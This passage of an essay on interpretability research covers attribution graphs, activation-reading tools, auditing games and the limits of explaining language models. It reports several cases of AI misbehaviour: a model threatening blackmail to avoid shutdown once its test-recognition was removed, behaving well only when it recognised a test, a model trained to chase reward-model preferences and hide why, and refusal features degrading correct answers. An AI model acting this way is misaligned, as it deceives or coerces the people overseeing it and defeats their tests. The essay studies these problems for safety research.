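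A model's description of how it reached an answer may not match what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its internal features showed a different method. One group of features gave a rough estimate near 92, another gave the last digit, 5, from the 6 and 9 at the ends of the two numbers, and the model combined the two. A model learns to explain sums by imitating people's explanations and learns to do sums separately, so its account of its own reasoning is another behaviour that researchers need to explain.

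### Following the steps behind one word

Lindsey and colleagues found those groups of features with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a model to one particular word. Making one takes several stages:

1. Train a replacement model, in which more readable features do the work of the original's neurons. For Haiku the team used 30 million features.
2. Run it on a single prompt and record which features are active.
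3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The features become points in the diagram and the contributions become lines between them.
4. Remove the weak points and lines, then group features with similar meanings by hand.

The replacement doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers add a correction wherever the two differ. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size gives some idea of how much the graph leaves out.

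The team studied how Haiku writes rhyming poetry by giving it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", so the planned ending influenced the words before it. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the second line and then choosing a word that rhymed.

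To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. The intervention had no effect at other positions in the line, strong evidence that the model stores its plan at the line break. However, the team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

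This was one of their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and say that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because if it found no problem, there would be a significant chance that it had missed one.

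### Why Haiku picked the wrong answer

These graphs show what information attention moved, but they take where the model attended as fixed and don't explain it. This gap matters for harm pressure. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to explain where a model attends, and Goel's team used the same approach.

At each position in a text, an attention head computes a query, a list of numbers that works roughly like a search request. It compares this with a key, another list of numbers, at each earlier position. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a score, and the head copies most from the positions with the highest scores. The query and the key are each roughly a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for each pair:

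score = (q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

On an ordinary multiple-choice question, some attention heads have a query feature that means roughly "an answer is needed here". This feature and a key feature that marks the correct answer together produce a high attention score, so the heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. The team considered three explanations of how a mention of harm could disrupt this process.

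Perhaps it changed which answer the model represented as correct. If so, the "correct answer" feature should have moved to the wrong option. The feature became weaker overall, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right one.

The heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the right one, so the problem had to arise before the later parts of the model. If the heads had selected the right answer and a later part had reversed it, the heads should still have attended mainly to the right option.

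The remaining possibility was that something interfered with the heads themselves. The team found a plausible cause in a feature they named "refuse and redirect", because in general text it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the heads' queries, this feature combines with key features for harmful content to lower the attention score. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no direct effect on the "correct answer" feature.

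This could reverse an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right option normally scores 3 and the wrong one scores 1. Attention shares are proportional to e raised to the score, so the right option gets 88% of the attention the two share. If the right option contains more harmful content, the refusal feature might lower its score by 2.5 and the other's by only 0.3. The scores are then 0.5 and 0.7, the right option's share falls to 45%, and the model passes on the wrong letter.

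This looks more like interference than a deliberate lie, since no separate step seems to choose a wrong answer. Interference also fits an accuracy close to 50%.

### Turning activations into words

Goel's team had to know which features to examine. Several newer tools give a quicker first look by turning activations directly into words.

The Jacobian lens, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons, turns an activation into a list of single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to compute it. The researchers take the vector at some layer and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would affect the model's final vector, at the same position and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts, which gives one large table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a new activation, they multiply it by the table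 and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token:

word scores = last step (J × activation)

The averaging matters because a single prompt would mix what an activation generally leads the model to say with how the model is using it at that moment. The method is limited because it treats the effects of changes as if they simply added up, its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and its basic form misses any concept that takes more than one token to express.

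An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that developers train further to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million training examples with known answers, such as whether the text behind an activation was positive in tone. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their method named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

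A natural language autoencoder needs neither a question nor examples labelled with the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, turns an activation h into a written description. The other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the difference:

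error = (size of h − R(V(h)))²

If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. The Claude versions in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

But this formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both copies on summaries written by another model. The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true.

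A more basic problem with both kinds of written description is that an activation contains a good deal of information about the text that produced it, so a tool might reconstruct the text and then make a sensible guess, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The obvious control is to compare the tool with someone who has only the text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using AI agents, which had to predict how a model's behaviour would change when the researchers edited the prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

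This result is discouraging because an explanation is meant to predict what would happen if things were different. The tools may still be useful for suggesting ideas that nobody would have had from reading the transcript, but researchers then have to test those ideas some other way.

### Changing the internal state

The most direct test of whether an internal pattern affects a model's answer is to intervene and change the pattern. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. If the "spider" pattern had been only a by-product, replacing it should not have changed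 the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened by editing text. They repeated the carrot poem with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and their tool's description of the model's activation at the line break again mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were nonsense.

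Goel's team tried several interventions on harm pressure:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mention of harm | 100% |
| Harmful intent mentioned | 48.1% |
| Same, with "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Same, with "harm detection" strengthened on the wrong answer | 81% |
| Same, with "harm detection" suppressed on the right answer | No consistent recovery |
| Base model, harmful intent mentioned | 100% |

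The 93% figure is good evidence because careless interventions usually damage a model, and damage is unlikely to correct more than 50 wrong answers. Suppressing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which supports the claim that the feature acts through attention.

The results of the last two interventions are harder to reconcile. If the heads avoid whichever option looks more harmful, making the right answer look less harmful should help about as much as making the wrong one look more harmful. The team suggests the model may assess harm in many layers, so suppressing one feature isn't enough. They also found that the part of the activations their features didn't capture interacts with the refusal feature in ways they haven't worked out.

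Interventions can also reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In one Anthropic test, a model working as an email assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Without any intervention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never responds with blackmail, but the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic infers that the good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. This is worrying, although removing a pattern like "fictional" could also change other things about how the model reads a story.

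For this reason researchers should also try a meaningless intervention of the same size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with instructions that asked for an odd number but hinted at a reward for even ones. Adding a vector that changed "rewarded" to "penalised" produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. Researchers may also become able to choose what to change less haphazardly. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing it will affect behaviour.

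### Tracing the behaviour to training

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations and found references to the language well before the model switched to it. In one case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the prompt had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

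The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from very weak clues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the training data, which an outsider could not have done, and found such examples.

The harm pressure study hasn't got this far. Since the base model is unaffected, the behaviour must depend on something that changed in post-training. Post-training might have created the refusal mechanism, or it might have extended an existing one to new situations. Goel and colleagues don't know which, or whether particular examples were responsible.

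Checkpoints could help answer this, and for some open models anyone can download them. *harmfulness directions in olmo* tracks how the open OLMo models represent harm across checkpoints from pretraining and successive stages of post-training. The same comparison for Haiku could show whether the refusal feature and its effect on attention existed before post-training.

### Trying to prove the explanation wrong

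*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a very good test of how far this kind of work can mislead. It applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so it was easy to tell whether the methods worked. The researchers had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

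Researchers disabled each transistor in a chip in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 stopped some games but not others, because they do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that one game needed and another didn't. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only by *Donkey Kong* was specific to that game.

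Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable. Some switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. They recommended testing such methods on systems that people already understand.

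Interpretability researchers can easily make both mistakes, even though neural networks differ from chips. A researcher who knew only that suppressing one feature restored Haiku's accuracy might call it the "wrong answer feature". Goel's team avoided this by checking when the feature is active in general text. They also looked for related cases, and found signs of a similar mechanism when a user lists symptoms and the model recommends a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. Jonas and Kording also thought their experiments would have worked better if the chip had performed a single operation repeatedly. This is a good reason to use narrow tasks like two-choice questions, as long as nobody assumes the results apply to other tasks.

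Researchers can also fool themselves by finding meaning in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the random models, had a language model describe the resulting features, and scored how well each description matched the text that activated its feature. In many cases, especially with larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

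Even a network with random weights gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. The researchers recommend always including a random network for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are. Without these checks, a high score for readable descriptions of features or neurons means little.

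Researchers should also repeat the analysis from a different random start. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that many features appear in one run but not in another, and that these features are often quite readable. A conclusion that depends on one of them may be an artifact of the tool.

It also helps to check a result with a second method that could fail in a different way. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to do with a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Written descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an attribution graph, which showed the same thing. Both methods could still miss the same thing, but they are unlikely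 to produce the same false detail.

### A model with a planted secret

Jonas and Kording advised practising on systems with known answers. Researchers do this for language models with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal and others try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

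Researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal of getting high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, even where those scores are mistaken. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these and to conceal why. Researchers could use the other five to test whether it had learned the general goal or just 47 separate habits. It seems to have learned something general, because Lindsey and colleagues found it acting on preferences that its training had never rewarded.

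Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it comes from only one team, which lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which it needed more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on the training data. The data made the game easier than a real audit in one important way, because the planted goal came from documents that described it openly and a search for "reward model" could find them. If a model picked up a goal by accident, its training data probably wouldn't include a study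 explaining that goal.

### Handing the work to AI agents

People can't do all of this by hand. If somebody spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in Haiku's replacement model, without stopping, it would take 57 years. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions, and increasingly have AI agents run whole investigations.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes three agents. The first investigates a model using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. The second builds tests, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for worrying behaviour, and found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted. To allow larger comparisons, Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The agent released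 with it did best with tools that generate many varied prompts, though tools that look inside the model sometimes helped.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had an agent investigate the model from the auditing game. Given written descriptions of the model's activations, the agent could discover the hidden goal without any of the training data, something they had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They produced features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects those habits.

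The agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could search everything. The agents tended to assume the problem came from post-training, and when they had post-training data, they spent most of their effort on it.

Using one poorly understood model to investigate another has an obvious weakness, particularly if a third model grades the result, as Claude Opus 4.6 did here. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports and adjusted the grading instructions until Claude's grades agreed with theirs. This check is sensible, but it works only for cases that people can still judge. An agent's report on a real model would be much harder to grade because there would be no planted answer to compare it with.

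### What it costs and what outsiders can study

Some of these tools are cheap to train. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained an activation oracle in 10 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion weights, and in 90 for one with 70 billion. The published cost of training Olmo 3 works out to about $2 per chip-hour, and at that price the oracles would cost roughly $20 and $180. Natural language autoencoders are more expensive. The main stage of training for a 27-billion-weight model took a day and a half on 16 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost a little over $1,000.

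Autoencoders also take a lot of computation to use. They write about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so a complete reading of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations and analyse selected parts instead. Skilled people's time is probably a bigger constraint, since someone still has to decide which questions to ask and which answers to doubt.

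Outsiders can do a lot with open models. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens and for its autoencoders, along with demonstrations on models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small J-lens experiment on an open model. Heap and colleagues, for example, did their work at the University of Bristol. Outsiders can also trace Olmo's behaviour back to its training data.

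The largest open models are harder to study. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but training two more copies of a model that size is beyond almost any university. Closed models are harder still. Anyone can write a set of two-choice questions, add statements of harmful intent, and find out whether GPT-6 Astra gives in to harm pressure, but if it does, only OpenAI can check whether a refusal feature is the cause. Results from an open model can suggest where to look, but networks with the same behaviour can work differently inside, as the Clock and the Pizza did.

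## Whether complete explanation is possible, and whether it is needed

Even the best studies of Claude and Llama explain one behaviour at a time, and usually only in part. A complete explanation would have to cover what a model does on every input and still be short enough for people to use. Some researchers think no such explanation exists, or that nobody could find or check it if it did. Others think this matters less than it seems, because a developer needs to know much less to fix one unwanted behaviour than to promise that a model has none.

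### Too many facts about balloons

The code that builds and trains an image-recognition network can take less than 100 lines, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people understand the code well and the weights hardly at all, and that this may never change. (Kording also worked on the microprocessor experiment.)

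Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about whether a skill can be compressed into a short list of rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books, and any short list leaves out a lot of information that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because most of its information comes from the world, and much of the world is arbitrary. Adults know, for example, that balloons can be rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact.

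They also had some evidence from real networks. At the time, researchers couldn't readily compress a network for ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reading those at one per second would take 28 hours and teach the reader very little, since the compressed networks made no more sense to people than the originals.

The argument needs two premises. The first, that a network's abilities depend on a mass of unrelated facts, is surely true of a language model. The second, that understanding a network requires a compact description that could do the network's job, is more doubtful. A librarian can explain how a library works without knowing what is in the books, and can predict what will happen if someone puts a book on the wrong shelf. Similarly, there could be a short account of how Llama looks up facts even though there is no short list of the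 facts. The 28 neurons that Llama uses for addition also handle hours, days and months, so one description covers many questions.

The reply works only where a network's methods are separate from its knowledge. Judging whether a joke is funny may depend on thousands of pieces of cultural knowledge and hardly any method. For abilities like that, Lillicrap and Kording could well be right that a full explanation would be about as long as the network.

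They recommend studying how networks learn instead, because the learning rules are short and knowing them helps people build new systems. But developers already know those rules exactly, and no one predicted from them that training GPT-4o on insecure code would lead it to recommend sleeping pills.

### Why a model is not like a gas

Physicists explain gases without tracking individual molecules. A litre of air contains more than 10²² of them, but a short formula relates the quantities that matter:

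pressure × volume = number of molecules × constant × temperature

Heating a sealed can of air from 20°C to 50°C (from 293 to 323 degrees above absolute zero) raises the pressure by about 10%, whatever any particular molecule is doing. Perhaps a few well-chosen quantities could describe a language model in the same way.

Lillicrap and Kording discuss this hope in relation to brains, and their objections apply to artificial networks too. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past positions. Their individual differences therefore cancel out, and with 10²² molecules the random variation in an average is about one part in 10¹¹. Training gives neurons different functions, so they are not interchangeable, and a network's weights preserve traces of text it processed months earlier. If a researcher swapped the outputs of the "John" neuron and one of the addition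 neurons, Llama would probably get both kinds of question wrong.

Loss behaves a little like temperature, since it is an average that follows a fairly simple law. But a single reply often matters to people who worry about AI, in a way that a single molecule rarely matters to anyone using the gas law. A model's average over a billion replies could look excellent even if one of them helped somebody make a weapon.

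### Which explanation is the right one?

A network can also have several short explanations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It uses the operation ⊕ ("exclusive or", or XOR), which gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The network has six parts:

| Part | Output |
|---|---|
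| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ each |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ ⊕ x₂ each |
| 6 | always 0 |

The network combines all six outputs with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the final answer is always x₂. Since part 1 alone gives x₂, a researcher might conclude that the network copies its second input. But combining parts 2 and 4 also gives x₂, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, so another researcher might conclude that the network compares the inputs and then undoes the comparison. Of the 64 possible selections of parts, 16 give the right answer on every input, and five of those contain no smaller selection that also works.

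In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that trained networks have the same problem. They trained very small networks on logic tasks such as XOR so that they could list every candidate explanation. In one XOR network they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network that only computes XOR.

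They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for places that might carry it out. To pass, an algorithm had to correctly predict the result every time they swapped internal states between inputs. Several algorithms passed, and a single algorithm could match several places in the same network.

Stricter tests can rule out rival explanations, though the surviving explanation may be longer. In the toy example, both researchers asked which parts are enough to produce the answer, and that question has several correct answers. If they instead disable parts of the whole network, the output is always 0 without part 1, x₁ ⊕ x₂ without part 2, and x₁ without part 4. Only a description that includes all five active parts predicts these results.

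Méloux's team also considers the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This seems right for many purposes, but it is less reassuring when two explanations agree on every test run so far and disagree about untested inputs.

### Searching for 28 neurons

The 28 addition neurons are all in one layer of Llama, and that layer has 14,336 neurons. There are nearly 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 28 of them, so nobody could have tried every combination. Finding the 28 took a cleverer way to search, and there may not always be one.

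Complete explanation is probably not possible, according to Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025). *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* proves that many versions of circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network that produces a given behaviour, are NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve them in a reasonable time as networks grow. In one version, the researcher only has to find a circuit, within a size limit, that gives the same output as the network on a single input, and the circuit may fail on every other input. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, and many versions remain hard even if the researcher accepts a circuit somewhat larger than necessary or a method that only usually works.

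These worst-case results show that no known method is quick for every possible network, including one designed to be as confusing as possible. Training might produce networks that are much easier to analyze, and Feucht and colleagues did find the 28 neurons. Airlines can schedule crews and engineers can check chip designs every day, though both problems are NP-hard, because real cases have structure that a search can exploit.

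Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that nobody knows what helpful structure trained networks have, so a more optimistic analysis would depend on guesswork. They also cite experiments in which existing search methods disagreed or found circuits that didn't match the model, and suggest that circuits are at least as hard to find in real networks as the theory implies. They may be right, but poor search methods would produce the same results even if the circuits were easy to find. Their proofs also concern plain networks without attention, although transformers contain such networks as components.

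Some useful searches take few tests. Suppose a researcher lists Llama's roughly 460,000 neurons and keeps only those up to some point. Keeping none fails and keeping all works, so at some point in the list, adding one more neuron makes the difference. To find that point, the researcher tests the first half of the list, then the first quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. About 19 tests are enough to find a circuit that works and one neuron that it can't work without.

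That circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, though. According to Hadad and colleagues, finding a circuit in which every neuron is necessary can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the network's size, which for Llama would be around 200 billion. Even then, the circuit could contain groups of neurons it doesn't need. In the toy network, parts 1, 2 and 3 work together and fail if any one is missing, but parts 2 and 3 only cancel each other out. A developer can use the quick search to learn how to break a behaviour, but not how the behaviour works.

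### What 120 correct answers show

Robert Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that testing could never support a theory of everything a large network does. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 test problems right, in his view, this shows only that those 120 entries are correct. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a short theory of how it multiplies. That theory implies that the calculator will be right for any pair of numbers, and tests support the theory.

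Worden thinks a neural network is like the table. The only theory of it is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to use that theory is to run the network. So passing a test on one prompt is no evidence of how the network will respond to even a very similar one. He says even a superintelligent AI could not do any better.

This goes too far, even for the table. If a share p of the entries is wrong and the tester chooses problems at random, the chance of passing n tests is:

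(1 − p)ⁿ

If 2.5% of the entries were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 120 tests would be just under 5%. So a tester who finds none can be fairly confident that fewer than 2.5% of the entries are wrong, without any theory of where they came from. As a rule of thumb, if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is unlikely to be above 3/n.

The calculation works only if future problems come from the same source as the test problems, and chatbot users' prompts often don't. Rare failures are also hard to rule out, since showing that a model fails less than once in a million prompts would take about three million tests without a failure. So a weaker version of Worden's claim holds. Testing can put an upper limit on how often a model fails in familiar use, but it can't show that the model never fails.

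The modular addition network is a counterexample to Worden's claim that no short theory of a network is possible. Its weights also looked like a catalogue of unrelated facts until researchers found the short method the network uses. Nobody has such a theory of a frontier model, but Worden hasn't shown that one is impossible.

Mathematicians can also prove things about infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and y lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so the neuron is active for every such input. Verification software carries limits like these through a whole network. Hadad and colleagues used it on image networks, running each network alongside a proposed circuit and asking the software to prove that:

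size of (circuit's output − network's output) ≤ δ, for every input within ε of a chosen picture

Here δ is the largest disagreement allowed between the circuit and the network, and ε is how far the picture can change. Ordinary methods check only a sample of inputs, and the circuits they find could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the picture. The researchers' method removed a part only if the software could prove that the remaining parts still matched the network.

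This partly answers Worden and the worst-case results, since verifying a network is itself NP-hard in general. But it works on fairly small image networks and in small regions around chosen pictures. A jailbreak is usually not a tiny variation on an already checked prompt. A developer who proved that a circuit matches a model would also still have to work out whether the circuit does anything dangerous.

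### Finding the cause of one bad reply

None of these arguments proves that a complete explanation of a language model is impossible, but together they are a good reason not to rely on a plan that requires one. How much a developer needs to understand depends on what the understanding is for.

Explanation is easiest when the purpose is to diagnose a behaviour that has already happened. The developer knows an input that causes it, has to explain only that behaviour, and can test a suspected cause by removing it. For example, Anthropic found that badly translated training examples were making Claude answer English prompts in Russian, without needing to understand unrelated abilities such as arithmetic.

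A diagnosis can still be difficult and important. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a hypothetical case in which a model puts a serious security hole into monitoring code, either deliberately or because it is confused. People are unlikely to respond properly without strong evidence about which it was, and he thinks interpretability researchers could realistically provide that evidence.

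Diagnosis can also rescue a broken test. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's researchers dealt with this. They recorded the model's activations on one prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested ordinary use, and subtracted the second from the first:

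v = activations(test) − activations(ordinary use)

They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, and the misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They did this without a detailed account of how the model recognises a test. As with the blackmail test, the intervention might have disturbed something else, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling this out is a core difficulty.

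### Watching for known trouble

Monitoring a model in use is harder because the developer doesn't know in advance which conversations will go wrong. However, a monitor can work without explaining anything if it detects a signal in the activations that reliably accompanies a known kind of problem, such as a request for help with a weapon. The developer also needs to know how often the monitor is wrong.

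Even a small error rate matters when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. The monitor could still be very useful if a slower, more careful check follows, because that check would have to cover only about 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million.

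To measure those error rates, developers need examples of the problem they are looking for. They can collect requests for weapons or write realistic ones, but they can't produce examples of a problem nobody has thought of.

### Ruling out the unknown

The most demanding purpose is to show that a model has no serious hidden problem, for example that it will never deceive its users. This claim covers every input and every mechanism that could produce deception, including mechanisms researchers have no name for, so a single counterexample would refute it.

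An incomplete explanation is therefore much less useful here. If researchers perfectly explained 99% of Llama's neurons, about 4,600 would remain unexplained, and Llama does much of its addition with 28. A dangerous behavior could easily depend only on the unexplained ones. Similarly, a researcher could explain every reply the insecure-code model gave to ordinary prompts and never learn about the tag that set it off.

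The theoretical arguments also apply most strongly here. Two explanations can match on every tested input but differ on the one that triggers the problem. Worst cases also matter, because people who attack a model look for them.

Tests of behaviour are especially weak evidence about deception, because a deceptive model might behave well when it recognised a test. Amodei compares relying on them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also points out that because developers don't understand how their models work, they can neither rule out hidden deception nor catch a model "red-handed" to show that the danger is real. He thinks this might be one reason the debate has become so polarised.

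Worden recommends that developers instead limit how much harm a badly behaved model can do. Steam locomotives ran on rails, so people judging their safety did not have to consider streets or beaches. Similarly, a simple outer system could block a model's dangerous actions, and engineers would need a theory only of the outer system. This is sensible for a model that controls one machine. But Worden accepts that a general assistant's outer system would have to predict how the assistant's actions affect people and society, and nobody has a short theory of that either.

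### Google DeepMind's change of plan

The original ambition was closer to ruling out unknown problems. testingthewaters quotes a founding paper from 2021 that compared the work to turning a finished program back into readable source code, and expressed hope that it might even help people anticipate safety problems in models that did not exist yet.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in 2025, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision for understanding AI models was "probably dead". In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to give robust guarantees, though he thought the field had already produced work useful for safety.

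In December 2025 his team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious work, including its own, and listed several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors that show no sign of going away. The results of interventions are hard to interpret because models can compensate when a researcher disables a component, as GPT-2 did with its backup heads. Modern systems also reason in long chains and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour much more complicated than the next-word predictions researchers used to study.

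The new approach is to choose a task with a measurable result and try the simplest method first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would show whether they have found anything real. This is partly a response to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, whose accuracy it was improving in early 2024 without finding out whether that made them more useful. Practical tests, like the one with harmful prompts, later showed that simpler tools did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for, although sparse autoencoders were good for finding unexpected ideas.

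Google DeepMind calls trying to reverse-engineer networks "one bet among several" and doesn't say that everyone should stop. It says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and investment.

In one of the critical replies posted under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter argues that the most important scientific discoveries rarely come from people who can say in advance what their work is for. Newton and Darwin would have struggled to explain the practical benefits of theories they had not yet invented, let alone benefits within ten years. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

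*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods are at a disadvantage when they compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, which don't also have to explain anything. If researchers keep only the methods that score best, the ones they keep may not help anyone understand models.

This is a real risk, since the vector that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet's activations was very useful but revealed little about how Sonnet recognises a test. However, some of the tasks that Google DeepMind suggests do measure understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. A method that does this well lets researchers answer what-if questions, which is much of what an explanation is for. The more serious limitation is that researchers can write such tasks only for problems they have already thought of.

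### Anthropic's change of plan

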